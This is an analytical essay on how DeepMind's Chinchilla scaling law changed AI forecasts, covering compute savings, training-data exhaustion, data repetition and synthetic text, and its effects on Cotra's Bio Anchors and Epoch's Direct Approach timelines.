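Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the saving slightly differently. They took the lowest loss that the 2020 law predicts for each compute budget and calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The saving was a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google published in 2022. They stopped at PaLM because developers probably trained later models, such as GPT-4, using the Chinchilla law.

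Their research group, Epoch AI, estimates that the introduction of the Chinchilla law was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. This comes from their eight-month halving time, since a twofold to fourfold saving amounts to one to two halvings. The range is too narrow because it treats the eight months as exact. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for each halving, which would widen the range to 2 to 44 months.

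A twofold to fourfold saving in compute is worth 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, but it brings a forecast forward by less than that, because effective compute also grows as developers add chips. The saving moves the forecast date 6.5 to 13 months earlier if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 3.5 to 7 months earlier if it grows 10.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues find a similar saving, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a compute budget they take as typical of 2023. With the refitted coefficients, the saving would be 2.4-fold. But they disagree with Ho and colleagues about algorithmic progress as a whole and about how much of it is like the Chinchilla correction.

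Ho and colleagues collected published results for 231 models on standard test texts and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with the year of publication. Extrapolating this fit over about a decade gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They assume that an innovation helps a small model as much as a large one, and they name this assumption as a reason for caution.

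Gundlach and colleagues experimented on a small modern transformer, reversing its improvements one at a time, including those to the optimiser, the encoding of word order and the normalisation of layers. They measured how much extra compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even after adding other papers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

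They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap widened with compute. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains look like this:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
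| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two accounts differ mainly because one measures progress against the calendar and the other against compute. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period, so a technique whose advantage grows with compute will look like a steady series of new discoveries in a dataset arranged by year. Gundlach and colleagues still find a total 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues do, and suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in their own exponents could explain the difference.

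That last possibility is serious because Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude of compute. Even with the curves anchored to a measured point, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total of 485-fold or almost 36,000-fold. The 3.7 figure for Chinchilla doesn't depend on those experiments, but it assumes developers followed the 2020 law, which Gundlach and colleagues say they can't confirm for many models.

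Neither study separates better algorithms from better text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that improvements in data quality may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares 2019 model designs and text collections with much later ones and finds a larger gain from the text, although it warns against reading the result too simply.

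The Chinchilla gain can't happen again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as the one exception to developers' practice of keeping their training settings close to the best available. But it can still look like continuing progress, because the gain from rebalancing, measured against a transformer trained with the 2020 split, grows with model size even if nobody has improved the split since 2022. A forecaster who extends a trend measured from that baseline is counting one discovery many times.

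### Nardo's arguments for shorter timelines

Nardo's 2022 report for Epoch AI listed eight ways in which Chinchilla should change forecasts, ranked by confidence. The claim that developers would run out of text sooner came first, and the two main arguments for shorter timelines came fifth and eighth.

The fixed-loss argument, in fifth place, is that developers had been using compute badly when training language models, so they could improve the models straight away without new algorithms or bigger budgets. The calculations above support this, but the improvement happens only once. Adopting the better split puts developers a few months ahead, and progress then continues at the old rate.

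Nardo also considered the objection that, for most combinations of parameters and tokens, especially very large ones, the Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss than the 2020 formula. Taken at face value, this means scaling achieves less than forecasters had thought, which should lengthen timelines. Nardo set the comparison aside because the 2020 formula has no irreducible loss and so must fail at large scale. That is a good reason to distrust the 2020 predictions, but a forecaster who had relied on them would still have had to expect less from scaling.

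The argument Nardo trusted least is that future algorithms must have a lot of room to make models more data-efficient, because people learn language from far less text than these models do. This matters under the Chinchilla law, where loss depends heavily on the amount of text. Under the 2020 law, the bottleneck was parameters, and the brain gives no similar reason to expect improvement there, because it has far more connections than any model of the time had parameters.

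A commenter, Felix Hofstätter, replied that this could just as well lengthen timelines, because growth in compute is fairly predictable and the arrival of new ideas is not. Nardo compared the situation to learning that a friend who ran the first half of a marathon in an hour and a half has had her shoelaces untied all along. You should now expect her to finish sooner, because she ran that fast with a handicap and will probably fix it. Nardo added that if you hadn't known her halfway time, the same news should make you expect a slower finish.

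Two other commenters found problems with this. Paradiddle pointed out that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, while research programmes can stall for years for lack of an insight. Matt Goldenberg argued that finding a large improvement shows that such improvements exist but also leaves one fewer to find, so the right conclusion depends on what you believed beforehand. A third, jacob_cannell, went further and took the amount of data needed as evidence that this kind of model would never scale to general intelligence.

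The analogy fits the split itself. DeepMind published the fault and the remedy together, and any developer could apply the remedy to the next run. For data efficiency, Paradiddle's objection seems right. In 2022 nobody had a method for learning from text as efficiently as a person does, and the scaling law couldn't be used to predict when someone might find one. Researchers have made some progress since, but a forecaster in 2022 would have needed other grounds for predicting it.

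### The money wasted on PaLM

Nardo calculated that Google wasted $9 million of the roughly $12 million it spent training PaLM. Using the same method as for Gopher, Nardo put PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 585 billion tokens into the 2022 formula and got a loss of 1.94. A model of 45 billion parameters trained on 1.75 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss but needs a quarter of the compute, so three-quarters of the budget was unnecessary.

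Two of the inputs need correcting: the coefficients and the token count, which is too low. The refitted coefficients alone reduce the waste from 75% to 49%. Ho and colleagues give PaLM 1.44 tokens per parameter, or about 780 billion tokens. With that figure, the waste falls to 42%, or $5 million of the $12 million. The cost of the run is also uncertain, because Nardo's source put it between $9 million and $23 million.

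Nardo blamed the waste on DeepMind not sharing its results with Google Brain, the team that built PaLM, although Alphabet owned both. If so, this is a small example of how a private scaling law can matter, because for some months one laboratory could train more efficiently than the other without anyone outside Alphabet being able to tell.

By the corrected calculation, saving compute requires more text. To match PaLM with 42% less compute, Google would have needed to train a model of about 116 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, 2.7 times as many as it used. The run that matches Gopher needs nearly three times the text Gopher was trained on.

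### How fast equal scaling uses text

For every tenfold increase in compute, a developer needs 1.9 times as much text under the 2020 law and 3.1 times as much under the refitted Chinchilla law. In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist estimated in *chinchilla's wild implications* that all publicly available text came to about 3.2 trillion tokens, a figure that Nardo adopted. Under the refitted law, a compute-optimal run needs that much text at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times Gopher's budget, whereas under the 2020 law it would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, compute-optimal runs would need all of that text about eight years earlier than the 2020 law implied.

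Nardo's own estimate of the difference was smaller because it started from what developers had been doing rather than from the 2020 law. On the existing trend in training-set sizes, the largest models would use all 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025. If developers switched to the Chinchilla split in April 2022, the largest models would use them all in December 2023. Once that happened, Nardo expected all further compute to go into larger models.

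Running out of text doesn't stop progress at once. The table shows what the refitted formula implies if a developer can't get more than 3.2 trillion tokens and uses each one once. The last column divides the developer's compute by the compute that a run with unlimited text would need to reach the same loss.

| Budget (FLOP) | Best number of tokens | Compute lost to a limit of 3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
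| 10²⁵ | 5.3 trillion | 1.1-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 16 trillion | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁷ | 50 trillion | 11-fold |

Limited data wastes little compute at first, because loss changes little near the best split between model size and data. By 10²⁶ FLOP, it wastes more than the saving calculated for Gopher. However large the model, its loss could never fall below that of a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with unlimited data, because a larger model does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

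The shortage of text limits how much the correction can bring forward the true date, but it can't make the correction delay that date, because the supply of text was the same before and after DeepMind published. A developer who stuck to the 2020 split at 10²⁶ FLOP would use only 480 billion tokens and do far worse. A run with the best split could reach the same loss with 39 times less compute and about 2.7 trillion tokens, which is within the limit. The effect on a forecaster's estimate is different, because someone who had believed the 2020 law had no reason to worry about text for many years, and in 2022 learned that it might run short within two years.

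### What happened to the exhaustion dates

Developers had not run out of text by December 2023 or May 2025, because the estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens was far too low. In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, some of which earlier models had generated. The supply of usable text depends on how much effort developers put into collecting and filtering it. In 2019 a standard open collection held about 9 billion tokens, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, and covered only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet.

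Nardo was right about the direction, since training sets grew quickly after 2022 and Llama 3 used about 38 tokens per parameter, well above the Chinchilla ratio. Later forecasts put the exhaustion of training data several years further out. A post introducing *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* puts it between 2028 and 2031 and forecasts slower progress then. The underlying arithmetic is sound, but the first estimate was so far off that forecasters should probably treat such dates as uncertain by years.

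The best text is already scarce. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw web text is plentiful, but that developers filter it heavily and reuse the best parts. In mathematics, computer code and less widely spoken languages, the available text can be orders of magnitude smaller than a large compute budget could use.

### Repeated text

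The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new, so it gives no warning of when this stops working. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed replacing D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a fitted constant. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, later ones are worth less, and the effective number of tokens never exceeds U × (1 + R*). The common rule of thumb that four passes are about right comes from this line of work.

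Lovelace and colleagues found that this formula misses something important, which is that too much repetition makes a model worse. The model starts to memorise its training text and predicts new text less well, and larger models do this sooner. The simplest version of their law keeps the Chinchilla terms, counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and adds a penalty of P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. They tested the advice of each law by training the models it recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

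| Law | Recommended model | Passes over the text | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million parameters | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million parameters | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion parameters | 3 | 17.7 |

The Chinchilla recommendation had reached a perplexity of 19.0 with half as much compute and the same text, so a developer who followed it would have doubled the budget and ended up with a worse model. When text is scarce, the best use of extra compute is to train a larger model on less text, which partly reverses the advice of 2022. Lovelace and colleagues also found that much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. This is a modest example of the data efficiency Nardo had hoped for.

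Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less hopeful about repetition at scale. They found that a repeated token loses value relative to a new one as models grow and as text becomes more plentiful. In their fitted formula, repeating a dataset endlessly is worth at most as much as adding new text about four times its size, for a model of 600 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. For a model the size of Chinchilla, it would be worth little more than adding half the dataset's size in new text. They conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters. But their largest model had 600 million, so both that conclusion and the figure for a Chinchilla-sized model are extrapolations.

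*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes a third approach. It fixes the amount of unique text, assumes unlimited compute, and models the lowest loss a developer can reach at each model size. If unique text ever limits frontier training more than compute does, the split of compute that Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about will no longer be the main decision.

### Synthetic text

In the comments on Nardo's report, ESRogs predicted that developers would get around the shortage by having models write new training text and then selecting the good parts. Developers have done this, and several studies have measured the benefit. Qin and colleagues cite one in which rewriting web pages in more structured styles made training about three times faster, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times faster. Both savings are larger than the saving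 from correcting the split at Gopher's scale.

Their own results are more mixed. Paraphrases worked better than repetition for small models with little training text, but the fitted law implies that they become ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. The model that wrote the paraphrases had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a better one might change the result. They also didn't count the compute used to write the paraphrases, which makes the method look more efficient than it is.

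Synthetic text is most useful where a program can check it. In 2022, Nardo predicted that AI would master tasks with abundant data sooner than others. For example, it would master elementary mathematics before high-school biology, because developers can generate unlimited problems for elementary mathematics but not for high-school biology. Nardo worried that AI might learn to do research on making AI more capable before it learned to do research on making AI safe, because the literature on capabilities is far larger.

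The same question now arises for records of people doing their jobs, which developers would need to train AI to do those jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that collecting millions of examples for every occupation would take years or decades. It concludes that such shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

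## Why the correction lengthened a forecast based on brain size

Developers need the extra text that Chinchilla recommends to use their compute well. That extra text pushes back the date forecast in Bio Anchors, which starts with the size of the model and calculates the data from that, so more text means more training compute.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), a model that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She told the podcaster Daniel Filan that in practice this means the economy growing ten times faster than today and doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She made six estimates of the compute required, which she called anchors because each starts from a biological quantity. Three of them, the neural-network anchors, carry 65% of the weight in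 her forecast, and the Chinchilla correction mainly affects those.

### From a brain to a number of parameters

The neural-network anchors begin with how much computing a brain does. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated this from synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one to ten floating-point operations. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated processing internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much work as a synapse to change the total.

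Cotra then multiplied the estimate of the brain's computing by ten. She thought a transformative model might need only a tenth of what the brain uses, since it wouldn't have to do everything a person can. But she also judged that human designs tend to be roughly a hundred times less efficient than nature's. An eye, for example, is smaller than a camera, takes fewer resources to make and sees more detail. The resulting model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words.

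Cotra derived the number of parameters from how neural networks were built in 2020. Those networks used each parameter for 1 to 100 operations per run, and she expected a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. On those assumptions, a model using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second could have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

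This calculation doesn't use loss or test scores, so a discovery about how well models of a given size perform doesn't change the 3 × 10¹⁴ figure.

### From parameters to compute and a date

Training compute is then

C = F × H × K × N^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. K × N^α is the number of data points needed to train N parameters. Cotra centred α on 0.8, drawing on machine-learning theory and experiments.

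Cotra gave Filan several examples of what might count as one data point. A language model gets feedback after every word. A model playing StarCraft may get feedback only when it wins or loses after ten minutes, and a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. In the longest example, an animal lives for years before it reproduces or fails to.

She tried the formula on a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She gave it 3 billion parameters, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700, the formula gives

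3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The report prints 10¹¹ in the last bracket, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives the stated answer.)

For a brain-sized model, the horizon matters more than any other term in the formula. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges, one for each neural-network anchor. The third column below shows the product of the central values. The fourth shows her own medians, which come from full probability distributions. The weights come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

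| Horizon | Median length | Compute from central values | Cotra's median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (1 second to 17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 15% |
| Medium (17 minutes to 12 days) | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long (12 days to 32 years) | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP | 20% |

She argues for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably produced that ability, with feedback arriving once a generation. Her case for short horizons is that developers can often find quicker feedback. A person can rate each step of a long task, and some skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about twenty.

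Most training will probably mix horizons, and the average, or effective horizon, then depends on how quickly the amount of data falls as tasks get longer. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

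To convert the compute requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combining all six anchors gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and she rounded her median to 2050.

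### What the new exponent does

Under the Chinchilla correction, training data should grow in proportion to model size N, so the exponent α rises from 0.8 to 1. The FLOP needed to run a model also grow in proportion to N, so total training compute grows as N² instead of Cotra's N^1.8. The correction therefore multiplies the compute requirement by N^0.2, where N is measured relative to the model size at which the two estimates agree.

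Jacob Hilton did this calculation within days of the paper's release, in the comments on nostalgebraist's (2022) post *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If transformative models will be 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will need 100,000^0.2 = 10 times as much compute as Bio Anchors estimated. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast "on the order of a few years", to the extent that a forecaster relies on the neural-network anchors.

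If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra, the date-shift formula gives 1.8 years for a factor of ten. Hilton's figure better fits Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. The halving and doubling times above imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year, so a factor of ten takes 2.6 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, effective compute grows only through lower prices and better algorithms, and a factor of ten takes about four years.

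But ten is only one possible value for the factor:

| Change to Bio Anchors | Compute multiplied by | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, model 100,000 times larger (Hilton's example) | 10 | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| α = 1.17, from DeepMind's Approach 3 as published | 74 | 4.8 years | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| α = 0.95, from the 2024 refit of Approach 3 | 5.7 | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
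| α = 1, scaled up from GPT-3 to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | 4.4 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 20 data points per parameter, against Cotra's short-horizon median | 190 | 5.8 years | 4.1 years | 2.2 years |

The second and third rows keep Hilton's 100,000-fold increase and change only the exponent. The fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected made little difference to a developer choosing a model size, but here it changes the requirement 13-fold.

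The last row corrects both the number of data points and how it grows. Dividing Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and then by 32 seconds, gives about 3 × 10¹³ data points, or one for every ten parameters. The Chinchilla rule would require 200 times as many. The same comparison gives a factor of 19 for the long-horizon anchor.

These larger factors are less reliable. DeepMind's experiments measured how well models predict the next token, and they don't show that a model needs 20 data points per parameter when each data point is a year of activity.

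The delay to the whole forecast is smaller than the table suggests. If the neural-network anchors move by 1.8 years and nothing else changes, the average date moves by about 1.2 years. Two other anchors, based on the computing done by one brain over a lifetime and by all nervous systems during evolution, don't use a scaling law. The genome anchor does, but it sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. At that size, 20 data points per parameter is about 30% fewer than Cotra's formula requires, so the correction would make that anchor's date slightly earlier.

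### A prior that already allowed for it

On reflection, nostalgebraist thought the correction mattered less to Bio Anchors than it first seemed, because Cotra had given α a wide probability distribution, with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to N or faster.

A forecast with a wide prior changes less because it already gave some probability to the higher compute requirement. For a model 100,000 times larger, each 0.1 added to α multiplies compute by about three. Chinchilla makes optimistic values of α, well below 0.8, much less likely, but it is also evidence against pessimistic values. A forecaster who had feared an α of 1.2 should now expect to need a tenth as much compute.

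Cotra's central value of 0.8 was also much closer to Chinchilla's than the split that developers had been using. With the 2020 law's exponents, 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, data grows only as N^0.37. The 2020 paper also had a separate rule for how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, in which data grows as about N^0.74, close to Cotra's 0.8. If she had used 0.37, the correction would have multiplied the compute in Hilton's example by about 1,400.

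### Whether a cheaper method can delay AI

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Hilton that the paper should shorten timelines overall, because developers now knew how to reach any level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that the true date would move earlier, unless finding enough data became a practical problem, but said the Bio Anchors date would still move later because its parameter count doesn't change.

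Kokotajlo's point is hard to dispute as a claim about the world. Anyone can still train a model by the 2020 recipe and get the same result as before, so adding a more efficient recipe can't raise the compute needed to reach a given performance.

The other side answers that Bio Anchors assumes a brain-sized model will be transformative once it has trained on enough data, and never specifies how well the model must perform. The correction raised the estimate of how much data is enough. If a transformative model does need to be that size, the old estimate was for a model trained on too little data.

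Applying the refitted Chinchilla formula to Cotra's central values shows that each side is right about its own question. The calculation treats each data point as a token and extends the formula far beyond any experiment, so it can indicate only the direction of the change.

| | Parameters | Data points | Compute, relative to the old estimate | Date shift at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
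| Old estimate | 300 trillion | 650 trillion | 1 | none |
| Same size, with the amount of data that suits it | 300 trillion | 3,700 trillion | 5.6 | 16 months later |
| Same loss, with the best split | 107 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.76 | 3 months earlier |

A forecaster who thought the model in the first row would be transformative can now expect a model a third of the size to do as well with 24% less compute. But if the forecaster thought transformative AI required a brain-sized model trained on all the data it could use, the forecast now has to assume the compute in the second row.

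Hilton instead replied to Kokotajlo that the paper would shorten timelines by as much as Bio Anchors lengthened them only if it amounted to several years of progress beyond what people already expected. He didn't think it came close. The estimate of about half a year calculated from Gopher supports him.

nostalgebraist also saw a more general oddity in the method. Bio Anchors asks when developers will train a model that takes a certain amount of compute to run, so the forecast is always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model". Suppose someone found a way to get human-level research out of a model with a trillion parameters. The neural-network anchors would still give the date at which developers could train one with 300 trillion.

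This is a serious weakness, though the framework has a partial remedy. Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, then reduced it every year for algorithmic progress. A careful user could include Chinchilla in that reduction, as an advance that lowers the requirement, alongside the change in α that raises it. But the annual reduction is a fixed trend, so a particular discovery doesn't change it unless the user adjusts it by hand.

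Cotra fixed the size because, as she told Filan, forecasters who extrapolate from what AI can do rarely agree on what to measure. Some say that AI has automated only 0.1% of jobs, so it has a thousand years to go, while others say that it can already see, hear and use language, so it has only a few years to go. The brain's computation is uncertain by orders of magnitude, but people can at least argue about it in the same units.

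How much the update should change a forecaster's prediction depends on what other evidence they use. Someone who relies only on Bio Anchors has to accept the later date, unless they also revise the assumed model size. For someone who uses it as a rough starting point and adjusts for what current systems can do, the comparison with the brain is much too weak to outweigh direct evidence that developers can now train better models with the same compute.

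### Whether brains are short of data

Kokotajlo suggested applying the correction differently, by lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. The reasoning is that brains may be far larger than necessary because they learn from so little data.

Cotra estimates that a person would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Someone who did nothing but read for 30 years would get through about 3 billion. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that is one token per 100,000 parameters, whereas the Chinchilla rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter.

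Evolution had a plausible reason to produce such a lopsided design. In a training run, doubling the model takes as much compute as doubling the data. For an animal, doubling the data means a childhood twice as long, with more chances to die before reproducing, or senses that take in twice as much. A larger brain needs more energy, but that may well be the smaller burden. If so, brain size reflects how hard it is for animals to get more data, and a developer with plenty of text could match a person using a model much smaller than the brain.

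Taken literally, however, the argument implies that people should be about as capable as a small language model. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.53 for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. It predicts the same loss for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and such models fall far short of human ability. People must be learning in a way that the formula doesn't describe, or from data that the calculation leaves out.

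Evolution is one possible source of the missing data. A newborn's brain is not blank, and if the lives of all its ancestors count as training, then brains have had an enormous amount of data while their energy use has kept them small. In that case the conclusion reverses, and a developer with less data than evolution provided might need a model larger than a brain. But anything inherited from that training has to pass through the genome. At 750 million bytes, the genome is far too small to specify hundreds of trillions of synapses one by one, although it could still hold a very good learning procedure.

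People also choose what to learn from. A child asks questions and a student looks up the step they didn't follow, whereas the models in DeepMind's experiments were trained on whatever text came next. Active learning makes each example more useful, so a brain could need much less data than a language model of the same size.

The quality and kind of data differ as well. Schools teach from selected material in a sensible order, while much of the web is repetitive or worthless. People also learn through their senses. If these deliver a million bits a second, a 30-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly as many as the brain has synapses, and the shortage largely disappears. But sensory data can't be the whole explanation, because most of those bits are redundant, and Helen Keller became a successful writer after losing her sight and hearing in infancy.

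Even if a smaller model could match a person's present skills after much longer training, it might not meet Cotra's threshold for a transformative model, which must learn new jobs or new fields of research quickly. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so a forecaster who assumes a smaller model may be assuming one that learns too slowly to qualify.

These objections leave little support for any particular smaller number. Nardo started from the same gap between people and models and inferred that better learning algorithms must exist, which fits the evidence better than the idea that brains are oversized. But the argument does show that the brain is a weak guide to how large a model should be, since the same brain can seem to have too little data or plenty, depending on what counts as a data point.

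### When a revision delays the forecast

If a forecaster fixes the model's size at N parameters, the compute required is proportional to N multiplied by the amount of data a model of that size needs. The forecast date therefore moves later if a revision calls for more data per parameter, and earlier if it calls for less.

If the forecaster holds performance fixed, the requirement is the smallest compute that reaches a given loss with any combination of N and D, so finding a better combination can only reduce it. The forecast can still move later if the revised law also predicts a higher loss for the same run, as the 2024 refit did at large budgets, but that delay comes from the higher predicted loss, not from the new split between N and D.

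Performance is the better quantity to hold fixed, because whether a model transforms the economy depends on what it can do. But a forecaster who holds performance fixed needs to know what loss corresponds to a model capable of that transformation.

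## How loss relates to capability thresholds

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to calculate how low a model's loss would have to be for it to do a scientist's work. Its method, the Direct Approach, derives the threshold from the Chinchilla formula rather than from a comparison to the brain. Epoch assumed that if nobody can tell a model's work from a person's, the model is as good as the person at that task. It chose writing scientific papers as the task because it expected software to transform society mainly by automating science.

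### From loss to text that passes as human

The calculation starts with the reducible loss, L − E, where L is the model's loss and E is the irreducible loss. If E accurately measures how unpredictable human text is, the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from those that describe human writing. With a reducible loss of zero, nobody could distinguish the model's text from human text.

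Now imagine an ideal judge, who reads a text token by token and knows how likely a person and the model were to write each one. If a person wrote the text, each token adds L − E on average to the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds reaches 90% confidence when the odds are nine to one, which takes about

ln(9) / (L − E) ≈ 2.2 / (L − E) tokens

By the refitted formula, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of about 0.16, so the ideal judge would need only 14 tokens.

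People are worse than an ideal judge, so Epoch multiplied the number of tokens such a judge needs by a human slowdown factor. It did not measure this factor, although it described an experiment that could. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports that Epoch's interactive model put the factor between 6.6 and 433, with a 10% chance that it is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. An AI model reaches the threshold when a human judge would need to read more than the length of an average scientific paper. Dividing that length by the slowdown factor gives the number of tokens for an ideal judge, from which Epoch derives the reducible loss and then the training compute.

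Epoch treats the result as an upper bound, because AI could automate science without imitating scientists perfectly, or transform society in some other way. To get a date, Epoch turned the compute requirement into a probability distribution and ruled out the amounts that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. It then combined this distribution with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The median date for transformative AI was 2033, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 79% chance by 2100.

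Convergence Analysis, which studies scenarios for AI's future, changed the two least certain inputs in the interactive model:

| Assumption | Median date |
|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Text ten times as long | 2057 |

The forecast dates move so far because reducible loss falls slowly as compute (C) increases. Under the 2022 coefficients it falls as C^−0.155, so a model that has to pass as human for ten times as long needs about three million times as much compute. Changing the assumptions to lower the compute requirement had little effect, since the forecasting model already excluded the smallest requirements. Convergence Analysis did not find any of these assumptions wildly implausible, so a guess about how well people judge text can move the median date by four decades.

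### Why a higher floor brings this forecast forward

The 2024 refit delays the forecast for a threshold fixed at a loss of 1.88, but brings it forward in the Direct Approach, where the threshold is a distance above the irreducible loss, E. Raising E from 1.69 to 1.82 means that human text is less predictable than the 2022 formula implied, so a model with a given loss is closer to the human standard. The refitted exponents are also steeper, so reducible loss falls faster with compute C, as C^−0.178.

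The table shows the compute each set of coefficients implies. It assumes the best split between parameters and data and a slowdown factor of 50, which is near the middle of Epoch's range.

| Reducible loss | Text a human judge needs | Compute, 2022 coefficients | Compute, refitted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,200 tokens | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 27-fold |
| 0.02 | 5,500 tokens | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 58-fold |
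| 0.01 | 11,000 tokens | 3 × 10³² FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 105-fold |

For a text about as long as a paper, the refit reduces the compute requirement by a factor of roughly 100. Under the date-shift formula, this moves the date 3.6 years earlier if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or two years earlier if it grows 10.7-fold.

Convergence Analysis reran the forecast with both sets of coefficients and found a larger shift:

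| | 2022 coefficients | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Chance by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median compute required | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |

These dates come from Epoch's Python notebook, which makes different assumptions from the interactive model. Convergence Analysis could not correct the 2033 median in the same way, because the interactive model does not let users change the scaling law. The rerun therefore shows the direction and rough size of the change, but it is not a new forecast.

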